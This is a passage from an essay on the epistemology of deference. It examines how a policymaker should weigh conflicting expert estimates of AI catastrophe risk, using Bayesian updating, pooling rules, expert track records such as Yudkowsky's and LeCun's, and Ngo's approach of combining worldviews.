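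The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets it out before criticising it. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are. If you weigh its opinion against your own, you will sometimes overrule it, and in those cases you will keep making mistakes at your own higher rate. You can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and otherwise red. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time if they vary their guesses at random:

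0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Lackey replies that people would do even better to follow the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. But they can't recognise a doubtful claim without using their own evidence, which preemption requires them to set aside.

Lackey's most serious objection is that preemption leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. Someone raised in a cult may sincerely judge its leader to be the best guide to the truth, because the cult has shaped their standards. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous statement can show that someone is not an authority. For example, a patient would stop trusting a doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey responds that the prescription seems outrageous only because the patient weighs it against what they already know about pills.

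In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that the problem of bad authorities also affects newer versions of the preemption thesis. Hexsel, another philosopher, defends a narrower version that lets people disagree with authorities in limited cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them vulnerable to predatory experts.

For AI policy, a simpler objection is enough, namely that preemption gives no usable advice when two authorities contradict each other. The decision-maker can't replace an estimate of 10% with both 95% and 0.1%, and choosing between them means weighing evidence about who is right. Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh with everything else. Jurors already do this when the prosecution and the defence call opposing experts. Public officials have a further reason to treat experts as advisers. Ward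 (2016) argues in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* that only a weak form of deference is appropriate in court, or in any other setting where people must be able to justify publicly why they relied on an expert.

### More information or better judgement

How much an adviser's opinion should count depends partly on why the adviser knows better. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what the information supports. Elga separates the same two qualities with the example of a weather forecaster. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been seeding the clouds. If this second forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, you should ask what she would believe if she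 knew about the seeding, rather than copy her figure.

An engineer who has seen unpublished tests of a new AI system is a database expert, so the best response is to ask for the results. Once the decision-maker has them, the engineer's estimate adds much less. An analyst expert's estimate still matters after both sides have shared everything they know. Most of the dispute about AI catastrophe seems to be about judgement rather than information, because the sceptics and concerned experts who spent eight weeks exchanging arguments barely changed their estimates. The decision-maker therefore has to decide whose judgement is better, which is harder than comparing what people know. Track records can help, though they are short.

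Adopting an authority's estimate in full isn't always best, even when the authority is clearly a better judge than you. *Local Trust*, an online essay on deference, gives the example of a forecaster who is better than you at predicting the weather. It explains that if she says 75%, you might reasonably settle on 70%, because your own credence can still contain useful information. You would rather act on her estimate than on your original one, but combining them is better still.

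### The authority's statement as evidence

Zagzebski's account and the decision-maker's problem also differ in what each takes as given. According to McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, her first cases concern what an authority believes, while a decision-maker usually has only what the authority says. Bayes' rule shows how to treat that statement as evidence. Write the decision-maker's estimate as odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the authority would make this statement if the danger were real, divided by the probability that the authority would make it if the danger were not:

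new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the decision-maker puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks the pessimist would be 60% likely to give this warning in a world headed for catastrophe and 20% likely in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the decision-maker's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the estimate to 25%. If the optimist's reassurance is three times as likely in a safe world, it lowers the estimate from 10% to about 3.6%.

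If an authority would say the same thing in either world, their statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 10%, even if the authority is sincere and very well informed. For example, suppose someone became certain of disaster long before modern AI systems existed, and no result from those systems could reassure them. Their warning is no evidence of what the systems have turned out to be like. The same is true of reassurance from an optimist whom no result could alarm. Either person's arguments may still be good, and the decision-maker can examine those directly.

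This calculation also shows how much trust it takes to adopt an authority's estimate outright. Adopting the pessimist's 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 171. Even if the pessimist would certainly give the warning in a dangerous world, the chance of the same warning in a safe world would have to be below about 0.6%. To adopt the optimist's 0.1%, the decision-maker would have to believe that the chance of such reassurance in a dangerous world is below 0.9%. Few people familiar with experts' disagreements about the future would trust any expert that much.

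Nobody can measure these likelihoods precisely, and the ratio of 3 is only an illustration. But decision-makers can still ask what the authority would have said if the danger were not real, and the answer limits how far they should move their own estimate.

### Averages and odds

Because likelihood ratios are hard to estimate, people often use a pooling rule, which is a formula for combining several probabilities into one. The simplest is the average. Another is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together, takes the square root for two people or the cube root for three, and converts the result back to a probability. The decision-maker's odds are 1/9 and the pessimist's are 19. Their product is about 2.11, and its square root is about 1.45, which converts to a probability of 59%. Elga says that his equal weight view doesn't in general call for plain averaging, so someone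 who accepts it still has to choose a rule.

| Estimates combined | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 95% | 52.5% | 59% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10%, 95% and 0.1% | 35% | 11% |

The rules give nearly the same result for the pessimist but very different results for the optimist. Averaging works in percentage points, and the optimist is less than 10 points away from the decision-maker. Even an optimist who put the risk at zero would only lower an equal average to 5%, half the decision-maker's own estimate. Measured by the ratio of their odds, the optimist is almost as far from the decision-maker as the pessimist is, and the geometric mean goes halfway in either direction.

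Averaging with the pessimist raises the decision-maker's estimate as much as seeing evidence ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, while averaging with the optimist lowers it only as much as seeing evidence about twice as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. With the geometric mean, these likelihood ratios are 13 and 10.5. A decision-maker who averages therefore treats the pessimist's statement as much stronger evidence than the optimist's, perhaps without intending to.

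This can still be reasonable. Suppose the decision-maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the optimist's way of assessing AI is the right one, and that otherwise 10% is the right estimate. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%.

Although the optimist may well be right, the chance that they are wrong leaves half of the original risk. To get down to the geometric mean's 1% by averaging, the decision-maker would have to be about 90% confident in the optimist's approach. Averaging therefore suits disputes about which picture of the world is correct, including much of the disagreement about AI. The weights don't have to be equal. The 25% estimate in the previous example is also an average, with about 18% of the weight on the pessimist.

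When new evidence arrives, the average of two probabilities depends on whether people update before or after averaging, although the order shouldn't matter. Suppose the decision-maker and the pessimist, whose estimates are 10% and 95%, see a test result that both consider three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. If they update first, they move to 25% and 98.3%, which average 61.6%. If they average first and then update, they get 76.8%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds avoids this problem and gives 81.3% in either order.

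But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the optimist said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would fall from 1% to 0.3%, while the average would stay at about 5%. That difference in the optimist's answer means little, because such answers depend so much on wording. An estimate of exactly 0% would pull the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other estimates were. Averaging therefore seems safer when one of the estimates is extremely low, as long as the decision-maker chooses the weights deliberately.

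Both rules always give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, but separate pieces of evidence can justify going outside that range. Suppose two people both start at 5%, and each then learns something different that raises their estimate to 10%. When they meet, each should count both discoveries, which together raise the estimate to 19%. Either pooling rule would leave them at 10%. Decision-makers should therefore ask authorities what their estimates are based on before combining them.

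### Ten authorities or one

The same warning from many authorities is stronger evidence if they reached their conclusions independently. If ten authorities did so, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 3^10, or 59,049. That would raise a decision-maker's estimate from 10% to 99.98%. But if nine of them had simply accepted what the tenth told them, they would have agreed with the tenth whether or not the danger was real. The combined ratio would still be 3, and the estimate would rise only to 25%.

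Most real groups are somewhere in between. If each of the nine checked the argument a little, so that each one's agreement is 1.1 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the ten warnings together would raise the estimate to 44%. How far the estimate should move depends on whether each person would have noticed and objected if the first authority had been wrong.

Kelly illustrates this with a story from the philosopher G. A. Cohen about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Almost all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted it, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it, as a leading thinker there did. Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. Kelly concludes that a student who believes something because a teacher does adds no new evidence to the teacher's opinion, even though following a good teacher may make the student more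 reliable. He also credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that people can duplicate one another's opinions without contact. If two people would always respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement should count as only one opinion.

AI risk has similar schools of thought. Ten researchers who learned the case for doom from the same few writers don't provide ten independent assessments, and neither do ten engineers who learned at the same company that such fears are science fiction. Pooling rules don't correct for this by themselves. If a decision-maker at 10% averages equally with one pessimist at 95%, the result is 52.5%, but with ten copies of that pessimist it rises to 87%. A decision-maker would do better to group the authorities by where their views came from and then decide how much weight each group deserves.

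A decision-maker also has to count authorities on both sides. Among thousands of AI researchers, a few will put the risk at 95% and a few at 0.1% whether or not the danger is real, so the existence of one such person is almost no evidence. Journalists and campaigners are likely to quote these people more often than the rest. In the earlier calculation, the pessimist's warning alone raised the estimate from 10% to 25%, and the optimist's reassurance alone lowered it to 3.6%. If both statements are independent evidence of the same strength, they cancel out and the estimate returns to 10%. Someone who hears only one of them will therefore have an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on which one they hear.

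If ignoring a real danger would be worse than worrying about a false one, decision-makers should act at a lower probability of catastrophe. But this doesn't make catastrophe more probable, so it doesn't justify listening mainly to pessimists when estimating the risk. Someone who raises their estimate for this reason and also lowers the probability at which they would act has counted the same concern twice.

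The pool should also include the many experts whose estimates fall between the extremes. When the decision-maker gave three estimates equal weight, the two extreme authorities had two-thirds of the influence, although surveys suggest that few experts hold such views. If each of them instead gets 5% of the weight and the remaining 90% goes to estimates of around 10%, the average is about 14% and the geometric mean of odds is about 10%. The choice between the two rules then matters much less than it did with equal weights, when they gave 35% and 11%.

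## How can a non-specialist judge which authority to trust?

A decision-maker should give an authority's statement more weight the more likely the authority is to be right, but a non-specialist has to judge that likelihood without knowing the subject well. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice with too little confidence in their own opinion to choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, ratings by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A decision-maker can find some evidence of each kind on AI risk, though all of it is weaker than one would like.

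### What a novice can check

Most premises of a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But the novice can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other can't do the same, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

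This test doesn't separate the two sides on AI risk well. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned experts could each summarise the other side's arguments. The test may work better on individuals, and on the parts of an argument that the decision-maker understands. A legislator can judge what a pessimist says about treaties, or what an optimist says about past regulation, and a careless mistake there is a reason to trust the rest of the argument less.

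Counting experts is unreliable when they copy one another, and Goldman shows that even partial copying can make an opinion worthless as extra evidence. Suppose a follower agrees with a leader 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong. The follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the follower sometimes dissents. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. The surveys on AI risk are some evidence against estimates of both 95% and 0.1%, since most respondents fall in between, but nobody knows how independently they formed their views.

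A non-specialist can't settle the dispute by comparing credentials. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone can be skilled at designing neural networks without being good at predicting what advanced AI will do to the world.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone will be able to check. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has expertise without becoming an expert. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

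Forecasts of extinction can't build up a record like this, because extinction happens at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecast. The years before the deadline also provide very little evidence. Suppose the pessimist who puts the risk at 95% by 2100 had put only 5% on a catastrophe before the end of 2026. Even if the optimist had been certain that nothing would happen by then, survival through 2026 would be only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as likely on the optimist's view, which should hardly change a decision-maker's view.

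The best substitute for a record on the risk itself is a record on nearer-term questions about technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, which gives no general reason to defer to either group. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk.

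Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and doubts that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. It argues that assessing the issue oneself is even less promising than assessing the experts, because experts' training gives them such a large advantage. That advantage seems smaller for AI catastrophes than for eclipses, since no expert has ever observed an AI catastrophe. A decision-maker who can't tell which authority is more reliable therefore has more reason than usual to keep examining the arguments as well as the authorities.

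### Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that treated humanity's death from AI as almost certain and proposed that people at least "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, thought many readers took this view seriously mainly because it was Yudkowsky's. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He did recommend reading Yudkowsky's arguments. His own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

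Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's forecasts that he considered dramatic and overconfident. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010" and to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was much of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The institute originally planned to build a superintelligent AI itself before nanotechnology arrived, and to create a new programming language, Flare, to do it. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought his small team could produce an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

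In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself and soon becomes vastly more capable than humans. The team would need little computing power, and the world would have changed little beforehand. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really meant that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded wrong except perhaps at the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point might take years. Garfinkel thinks the forecast was extreme even with these qualifications, and that the reasons for it were weak, including the fact that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte.

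Garfinkel's other examples depend more on his own view of the arguments. He thinks Yudkowsky treated the early case for AI risk as nearly decisive when it still had large gaps, and relied too much on coherence arguments, which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AIs will behave. He also complains that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. But a selected list can only show that someone has sometimes been very wrong, not how often they are wrong. In later reflections under the post, Garfinkel conceded that he had not really defended his conclusion, because he had done little to show how Yudkowsky's failures should be weighed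 against his long experience and his role in founding the field. He also wished he had explained how he found the examples, and thought he might drop the one about coherence arguments. He still believed that the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, replied to each example. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long since disavowed his opinions from that period. He thought most of the later claims were correct, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in their community. Garfinkel answered that few people respond to a school essay by founding an organisation and devoting years of their career to it. Another commenter added that someone who disavows a forecast has still made it. That seems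 right, although a forecaster who can explain an old mistake deserves more trust than one who would make it again. Yudkowsky has written at length about his early errors, but Garfinkel thinks those essays mainly explain why Yudkowsky was slow to worry about AI, not why his forecasts failed.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He wrote that in a new field, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention. He would defer to whole worldviews instead of single probabilities. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win a war but foresaw the atomic bomb years before others.

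The essayist Gwern Branwen also pointed out that hardly anyone took AI risk seriously when Yudkowsky began writing about it, and that many researchers do now. Garfinkel accepts that this counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but not that it makes his probabilities reliable. Garfinkel imagines someone who announced in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but the new estimates were still much closer to zero than to 50%. The early warning might have contained an insight and still have been far too confident.

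Szilard's kind of foresight in an authority is a good reason to study a danger. But someone deciding whether to support a worldwide ban also needs to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 95%, and Garfinkel's evidence matters more for that question.

Several forecasts have clearly failed. The nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared did not arrive by 2010, and his team did not build a superhuman AI by 2020. The 2008 forecast has done badly on computing power, since the leading AI systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous data centres. These systems have also improved over many releases. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so the idea that AI could speed up its own development looks much stronger than it did in 2008. The claim that this will produce a sudden leap remains untested.

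### The optimists' records

Hanson argued the more sceptical side in 2008, and his record is mixed too. Garfinkel notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Hanson also expected AI to need many specialised modules. Branwen points out that simple, general systems have instead taken over one specialised field after another, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought events had favoured Hanson on how gradual progress would be and how many groups would share in it, but that Hanson's predictions about when advanced AI would arrive looked bad.

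When he was still at Meta, LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A person would need 400,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. According to *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he concluded that human-level intelligence was "never going to happen" through training on text alone.

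Taken literally, this forecast has not failed, because the leading models now also learn from images and from trial and error. But a legislator would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that systems built on language models would remain weak at reasoning. These systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and as of late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

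LeCun's other criticisms are harder to score. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he listed abilities that AI systems still needed, including mental models of the world, consistent memory and planning. An AI that completes a day's programming must plan in some sense, but LeCun might answer that he meant something more demanding. According to The Decoder, he has also pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table. That described robots at the time, so it isn't evidence for or against his skill as a forecaster.

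In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal Dædalus, LeCun says that he had long advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, but didn't expect its main success to be in language. He was surprised that such simple prediction works so well for text. He was right early about the method but wrong about where it would succeed, and an admirer of Yudkowsky could describe Yudkowsky's record in much the same way.

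These records don't justify ignoring either man, but they suggest which way to correct their forecasts. Yudkowsky has tended to expect change too early and too suddenly. Among the optimists, Hanson expected it too late, and superforecasters, who gave low estimates of the risk, underestimated AI progress more than experts did. A decision-maker who gives Yudkowsky less weight because of his nanotechnology forecasts should also give the optimists less weight because of these errors.

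A fair comparison also needs the same kind of statement from both sides. Ngo warns that track records favour people who report their all-things-considered estimates, because those who state their own estimates will sound more extreme. Some statements can't be scored at all. Yudkowsky has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and LeCun's "never" can't come true on any particular date. Decision-makers can get better evidence by asking both kinds of authority for probabilities on events in the next year or two.

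### Wrong dates and real dangers

A forecaster can be wrong about when a technology will arrive but right that it would be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, defends Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast on these grounds. If people could build anything atom by atom, some might build weapons capable of destroying the world, so it was reasonable to worry. Yudkowsky expected the technology too early, but so did Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, by about as much. Bensinger doesn't think this excuses Yudkowsky, because someone who defers to a mistaken expert is still mistaken. His argument does make the error weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of danger.

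How serious an error about timing seems also depends on what other people believed. In 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. About 24 years later, one of his defenders argued that this was much closer to the truth than the view of almost everyone else, who would have given practically no chance of such an AI even by 2030. This defence assumes that superhuman AI will arrive soon. If it arrives in 2030, Yudkowsky's estimate was ten years early and the people who dismissed the idea were unprepared, but if it arrives in 2100, he was very wrong.

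Repeated false alarms count against a forecaster. One commenter argued that nobody should hold the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky, because if it had come true, nobody would be alive to notice. Another replied with a story in which you and your friend Eli are prisoners. Eli is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding in any given minute. Twelve hours later you are still alive, and Eli says there is probably a bomb in the light fixture too. By then you have clear reason to doubt him. If the device were a bomb, the chance of surviving just ten minutes would be 1 in 1,024, so after ten minutes an initial estimate of 99% should already have fallen to about 9%.

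The prisoners' evidence is so strong because Eli predicted that an explosion would happen almost immediately. A warning that spreads the danger over the rest of the century loses very little credibility with each year that passes without a disaster. The decision-maker should therefore ask how likely the authority thought a disaster was in the time that has already passed, and reduce their trust accordingly. An authority who keeps moving a confident deadline should lose more trust than one who always gave a wide range of dates.

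Timing matters more when the argument for danger depends on it. Garfinkel says that the early case for AI risk assumed a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability, which would leave people no time to correct mistakes. If progress is slower, that argument loses an important premise, though other arguments for danger may remain. Habryka replies that a week and four years are both too short for comfort. They disagree more about what happens after AI reaches human level than about when it gets there. A decision-maker can more safely ignore an authority's error about the date than an error about what follows.

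### Money, recruitment and social pressure

Financial interests are often easier to discover than track records. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Research funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a company's praise of its own drug is weaker evidence than its criticism of that drug.

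In AI, financial interests can favour either reassurance or alarm. Companies that sell AI save money if governments regulate it lightly. But they also advertise their product when they warn that it may become overwhelmingly powerful, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. Safety organisations depend on donors who believe in the danger. LeCun no longer works for Meta, but his new company builds world models as an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models have reached their limits. These interests don't prove that anyone is insincere, but they do make a statement more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when the head of an AI company supports a rule that would hurt that company more than its rivals.

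Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's bias, because the novice can't discover it by asking another member. People who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who find it silly are more likely to build AI or work on something else. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than average even if AI were safe. Garfinkel mentions this as a reason to distrust the average opinion of people who have thought hard about AI risk. But AI researchers in general aren't neutral judges either, since many have hardly considered the question and some would have to doubt the value of their own work to accept that the risk is serious. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, also reviews evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

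Social pressure also encourages both deference and dismissal. One philosopher who commented under Garfinkel's post admitted that anyone hoping to work in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of AI safety, has a selfish reason not to criticise Yudkowsky too strongly. A newcomer had wondered why so few people there challenged predictions of doom within ten years, and put it down to reverence. Machine-learning researchers can face the opposite pressure. A safety researcher had heard several of them dismiss the whole subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

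People who change their minds can be especially informative. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, publicly dismissed MIRI's concerns for years. He later shared many of them and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong, which Garfinkel counts as evidence of good judgement. According to Branwen, Karnofsky had assumed that mainstream AI experts had strong arguments against the danger, but after moving to San Francisco and talking to them, he found that they had barely thought about it. The move also brought him closer to people who were worried, so social influence may explain part of the change. But any decision-maker can repeat his test by asking dismissive experts for their arguments.

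## Should one combine beliefs first, or policies?

A decision-maker who knows how much to trust each authority can combine everyone's probabilities into an all-things-considered estimate and choose the policy that fits it. Alternatively, they can work out which policy follows from each authority's beliefs and then look for a compromise between the policies. The two methods can lead to different choices even with the same authorities and weights.

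Averaging advisers' conclusions can give a different result from averaging their premises. Suppose catastrophe requires that AI systems acquire harmful goals and that people then fail to stop them. One adviser gives each premise a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1, so their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.81 and 0.01. A decision-maker who trusts them equally and averages these conclusions gets 0.41. Averaging the premises first gives 0.5 for each, and multiplying them gives 0.25.

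The 41% is right if the decision-maker thinks that one adviser has the correct picture of AI but doesn't know which. Learning that AI systems do acquire harmful goals would then raise the decision-maker's trust in the first adviser from 50% to 90%, and so raise the chance that people fail to stop those systems from 50% to 82%. The chance that both premises are true is therefore half of 82%, or 41%. The 25% would be right if an adviser's being correct about one premise were no evidence that they are correct about the other, which is more plausible when one premise concerns software and the other concerns politics.

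Averaging the premises can also make a policy look better than any adviser thinks it is. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe without a ban at 90% and the chance that a ban would prevent it at 10%, while another puts them at 10% and 90%. Both then think there is a 9% chance that a ban will avert a catastrophe. A decision-maker who averages each premise gets 50% for both, and so 25% overall, and may support a ban that neither adviser considers worthwhile.

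### Ngo's policy approach

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gives a similar example about applying to university. In one worldview, you are very likely to get into MIT but would probably regret going. In another, you have almost no chance of getting in but would probably be happy there. Neither worldview gives you much reason to apply, but if you combine their answers to each question separately, you will see a fair chance of a fairly good opportunity.

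Ngo wrote the essay a few weeks after his argument with Garfinkel about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He uses "worldview" broadly, for anything from a scientific paradigm to one person's perspective, as long as it has implications that can be worked out without consulting another worldview. Ideally, people would merge their worldviews into a single coherent one. Ngo's proposal is for cases where they lack the time or understanding to do so, and it has three steps:

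1. Estimate how useful the advice from each worldview is, using its track record.
2. Work out which decisions matter most according to each worldview.
3. Combine the advice into one strategy, giving a worldview more influence if its advice is better and if the decision matters more according to it.

The university example shows only that people should combine whole chains of reasoning instead of separate premises. They could do this by calculating each option's expected value under each worldview and averaging the results. Ngo acknowledges this but thinks that few people do it and that it often wouldn't work. Success may mean cultural change under one worldview and technical research under another, with no obvious way to convert between them. If two worldviews have different values, their scales are also arbitrary. Multiplying every number in one of them by 1,000 doesn't change which option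 is best under that worldview, but it drastically changes the average. A worldview with enormous stakes can also determine every decision, however unlikely it is to be true.

Another of Ngo's reasons is that predicting well differs from advising well. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but could lose more from the one or two exceptions than they gain from all the rest. A set of principles may also serve people well without predicting anything in particular. Ngo also worries that anyone who averages the opinions of all the trustworthy people in the world will give their own almost no weight. If everyone does this, they will be deferring to opinions that other people formed by deferring.

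The problem of incompatible scales seems less serious for AI policy than Ngo's general argument suggests. Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about facts, so a decision-maker can compare a ban and a testing rule on one scale, by how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe and what each would cost. The problem is more serious when one authority also fears concentrated power, as LeCun does, and another hardly considers it.

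Ngo's distinction between forecasts and advice is more useful here. An authority who exaggerates every probability may still rank the options correctly. Ngo concludes that people who use forecasts to judge someone's advice should care more about whether the forecasts were novel and pointed in the right direction than about whether the probabilities were accurate. This works for deciding what to study, but less well for deciding on a ban, because an exaggerated probability can move a ban from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

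Ngo discusses four problems with his approach and considers none of them a strong objection. First, people have much less evidence about the quality of advice than about the accuracy of predictions, since they follow only a little of the advice they get. Second, a worldview should sometimes have more influence over certain people, such as those whose skills matter only if it is true. Ngo would settle this by imagining the bargain that the worldviews' representatives would strike before knowing which world they were in, though he leaves the details open. Third, he admits that such bargaining may be too complicated, because good negotiators need to understand one another and the approach is meant for people who can't. Fourth, the negotiators might threaten one another. He replies that people find the idea of a fair compromise intuitive, even without a formal theory of it.

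The remaining problem, and the most serious for AI policy, is that when two worldviews imply opposite actions, any choice will seem very bad according to one of them. Ngo answers that real decisions usually offer many options, and that people can split a budget. Each side can then buy what it wants most, so half the money usually gets it more than half the value it would get from all the money. But half a ban may be worth less than half as much as a full ban. If the ten countries with the most AI chips are equally able to build a dangerous system, and only five of them stop, a pessimist may expect the other five to build it anyway.

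### Parliaments, budgets and bans

Ngo compares his approach to a parliament in which each worldview has delegates in proportion to its weight. Philosophers developed this idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* compares it with several alternatives, using the example of a village that could feed more people by clearing a forest where an endangered species of monkey lives. The decision-maker has 40% credence in a worldview that favors saving the forest, and 30% in each of two others that favor clearing it. Acting on the most likely worldview would save the forest, a majority vote would clear it, and a compromise might clear half.

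The same methods also give different results in the running example. Suppose the decision-maker gives 40% weight to their own worldview, which favours compulsory testing, 30% to the pessimist's and 30% to the optimist's. Choosing the most likely worldview leads to testing, but the decision-maker would choose the same policy if they were certain of their own worldview, so the pessimist and the optimist have no effect. A majority vote also leads to testing. The optimist's delegates prefer it to a ban and the pessimist's delegates prefer it to doing nothing, so it wins 70% of the vote against either alternative.

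Averaging expected values could favour the ban. Suppose a ban would lower the risk from 95% to 15% according to the pessimist, from 10% to 2% according to the decision-maker and from 0.1% to zero according to the optimist. The weighted average reduction is

0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 27 percentage points,

and 24 of those points come from the pessimist. Rethink Priorities warns that this method can lead to fanaticism, in which a very implausible theory with huge stakes controls the decision. A weight of 30% is far from negligible, though. If the decision-maker really thinks the pessimist has a 30% chance of being right, the large reduction is a good reason to take the ban seriously. The majority vote hides this, because it counts how many delegates prefer each policy and ignores how much is at stake for them.

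Bargaining also takes the stakes into account. The pessimist's delegates might give up their influence over ordinary uses of AI in return for strict limits on the largest training projects. The optimist's delegates might accept this if small companies and university researchers could continue freely. Such a deal could satisfy someone who thinks that only enormous projects are dangerous, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want to outlaw research into more efficient training because they fear that small projects could become dangerous too. The decision-maker therefore needs to know what the pessimist believes about small projects to judge whether the compromise is any good for the pessimist.

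In Ngo's version of the parliament, delegates spread their votes over the options, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its votes. This gives even a small group of delegates some bargaining power. But if the rule were applied literally, a worldwide ban with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of being adopted by lot, which few citizens would accept.

Dividing resources among worldviews suits a funder much better than a legislator voting on a ban. Open Philanthropy practices what it calls worldview diversification, which it defines as putting significant resources behind several worldviews, though not necessarily in equal shares. It can fund research on both treaties and safety methods without one grant cancelling the other. A legislator can't divide a vote for or against a ban, but can divide staff, speaking time and support for smaller bills.

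### Does the amount of deference matter in practice?

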